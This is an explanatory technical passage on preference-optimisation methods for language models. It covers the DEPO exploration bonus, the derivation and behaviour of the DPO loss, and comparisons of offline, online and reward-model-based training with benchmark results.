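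### Rewarding poorly covered comparisons

Zhang, Tang and colleagues try to keep such responses in play. Their method, data-dependent exploration for preference optimisation (DEPO), describes each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the language model's internal representations of the two responses. It then adds a bonus to the training objective that depends on

c · √(ψᵀ M⁻¹ ψ)

where c sets the strength and the matrix M adds up ψψᵀ over all past comparisons, starting from a multiple of the identity matrix. If M starts as the identity and every past comparison points in one direction with length 1, the square root is 1 for that direction before any comparisons and 0.1 after 99 of them. It stays at 1 for directions at right angles, so the bonus favours differences that annotators have not yet judged.

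The regret bound grows with √T. When comparisons cover many directions, its main exploration term depends on the square root of the number of dimensions instead of the number itself. However, the bound grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards.

DEPO's gains were modest in three rounds of training with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where an existing reward model labelled the comparisons in place of human annotators. DEPO reached 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 40.1% for the best earlier exploration method and 36.1% for training without a bonus. On prompts like those used in training, the win rates were 74.1%, 73.2% and 72.5% respectively. Every method had the same number of rounds, so the results show that DEPO did better on a given budget, but not how many labels it would save.

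### Training on comparisons without a reward model

DEPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO uses the earlier result that a policy which is optimal for the penalised objective implies a reward for every response: λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for the prompt. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred response w and a rejected response l cancels the constant and gives the DPO loss:

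loss = −log σ(m), where m = λ log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − λ log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

Each update moves the policy along

λ (1 − σ(m)) (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l))

Training on stored pairs in this way needs no reward model, no critic and no new responses.

DPO also avoids the vanishing gradient, because its update contains no factor for how likely the policy is to write w. In the earlier example of a good response C with a probability of 0.0001, suppose the data contain a pair in which people preferred C to A. The first DPO update with λ = 0.1 then has a gradient of 0.05 on C's logit, 500 times the gradient from expected reward. DPO also cannot stall because of groups with identical rewards or a narrow range of reward-model scores. As with SFT, though, somebody must already have produced C.

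The loss can improve even as the preferred response becomes less likely, because it depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Suppose the preferred response w and the rejected response l both start with a probability of 0.01, and training lowers w to 0.005 and l to 0.0005. With λ = 0.1, the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.585 although w is now half as likely. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may not appear in the data at all. Tang and colleagues saw preferred responses become less likely in all their experiments, most clearly in offline ones. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, saw no substantial fall when they trained on fresh responses to mathematics problems, and adding a term to raise the probability of preferred responses did not help.

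DPO can also be unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw training diverge suddenly. They made this rarer by increasing the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator. This may have helped because Adam otherwise takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise.

### Offline and online training

The word "online" covers several arrangements that use different amounts of human labelling:

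| Method | New responses during training | New labels from annotators during training | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | No | No |
| Online DPO with a reward model | Yes | No | Yes |
| DEPO | Yes | Yes | No |
| Online RLHF of Asghari and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tang and colleagues compared the first two arrangements using a close relative of DPO. Both versions used the same loss and original comparisons. On four public datasets, the online version generally did better at a given KL divergence and reached a higher peak. This is surprising because the extra labels came from a model trained on the same data that the offline version used.

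Data close to what the policy was writing at the time helped close the gap between online and offline training. The match need not be exact, since a little shuffling did no harm. But when the team saved all the data from an online run, shuffled it and trained offline on it, most of the gap remained on three of the four datasets. Offline training on responses from a finished, high-quality policy improved only slightly on the SFT model, and using a larger policy did not close the gap either.

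Lanchantin and colleagues confirmed this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model to pick the best and worst of each group of responses. The AlpacaEval judge was GPT-4, and the Arena-Hard judge was GPT-4o.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, generator updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 |
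| DPO, generator updated every 5 steps | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Updating the generator every few steps gave most of the benefit, and on mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it continuously. With the learned reward, training at that interval was too unstable.

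The separate reward model explains some of the online advantage. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a reward model and a DPO policy of the same size on the same comparisons. The reward model was better at estimating preference probabilities and at picking the best and worst of several new responses. In another test, only the DPO policy could memorise randomly flipped labels, which suggests that DPO fits noise more easily.

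Training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy offline on both the reward model's probabilities and the original labels raised its average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0%. Three rounds of DPO on new responses labelled by the reward model reached 72.7%. Adding the probabilities therefore closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative training without any new responses.

Relying on a reward model is risky when the original labels are poor. With 45% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO's average win rate fell from 19% to 13% to 11% over the three rounds, while offline DPO scored 38%. Each round trained the policy further on the reward model's mistakes.

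Asghari and colleagues tried the remaining option, updating the policy directly from new labels. Their best attempt without a reward model did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues got strong results with online DPO, but they used a reward model to label every pair. Without a reward model, each label trains the policy on only one pair, whereas the online algorithm used 64 labels to update the policy on 256 pairs. DEPO might narrow the gap by choosing better pairs to label, but Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared it only with other methods that learn directly from labels.
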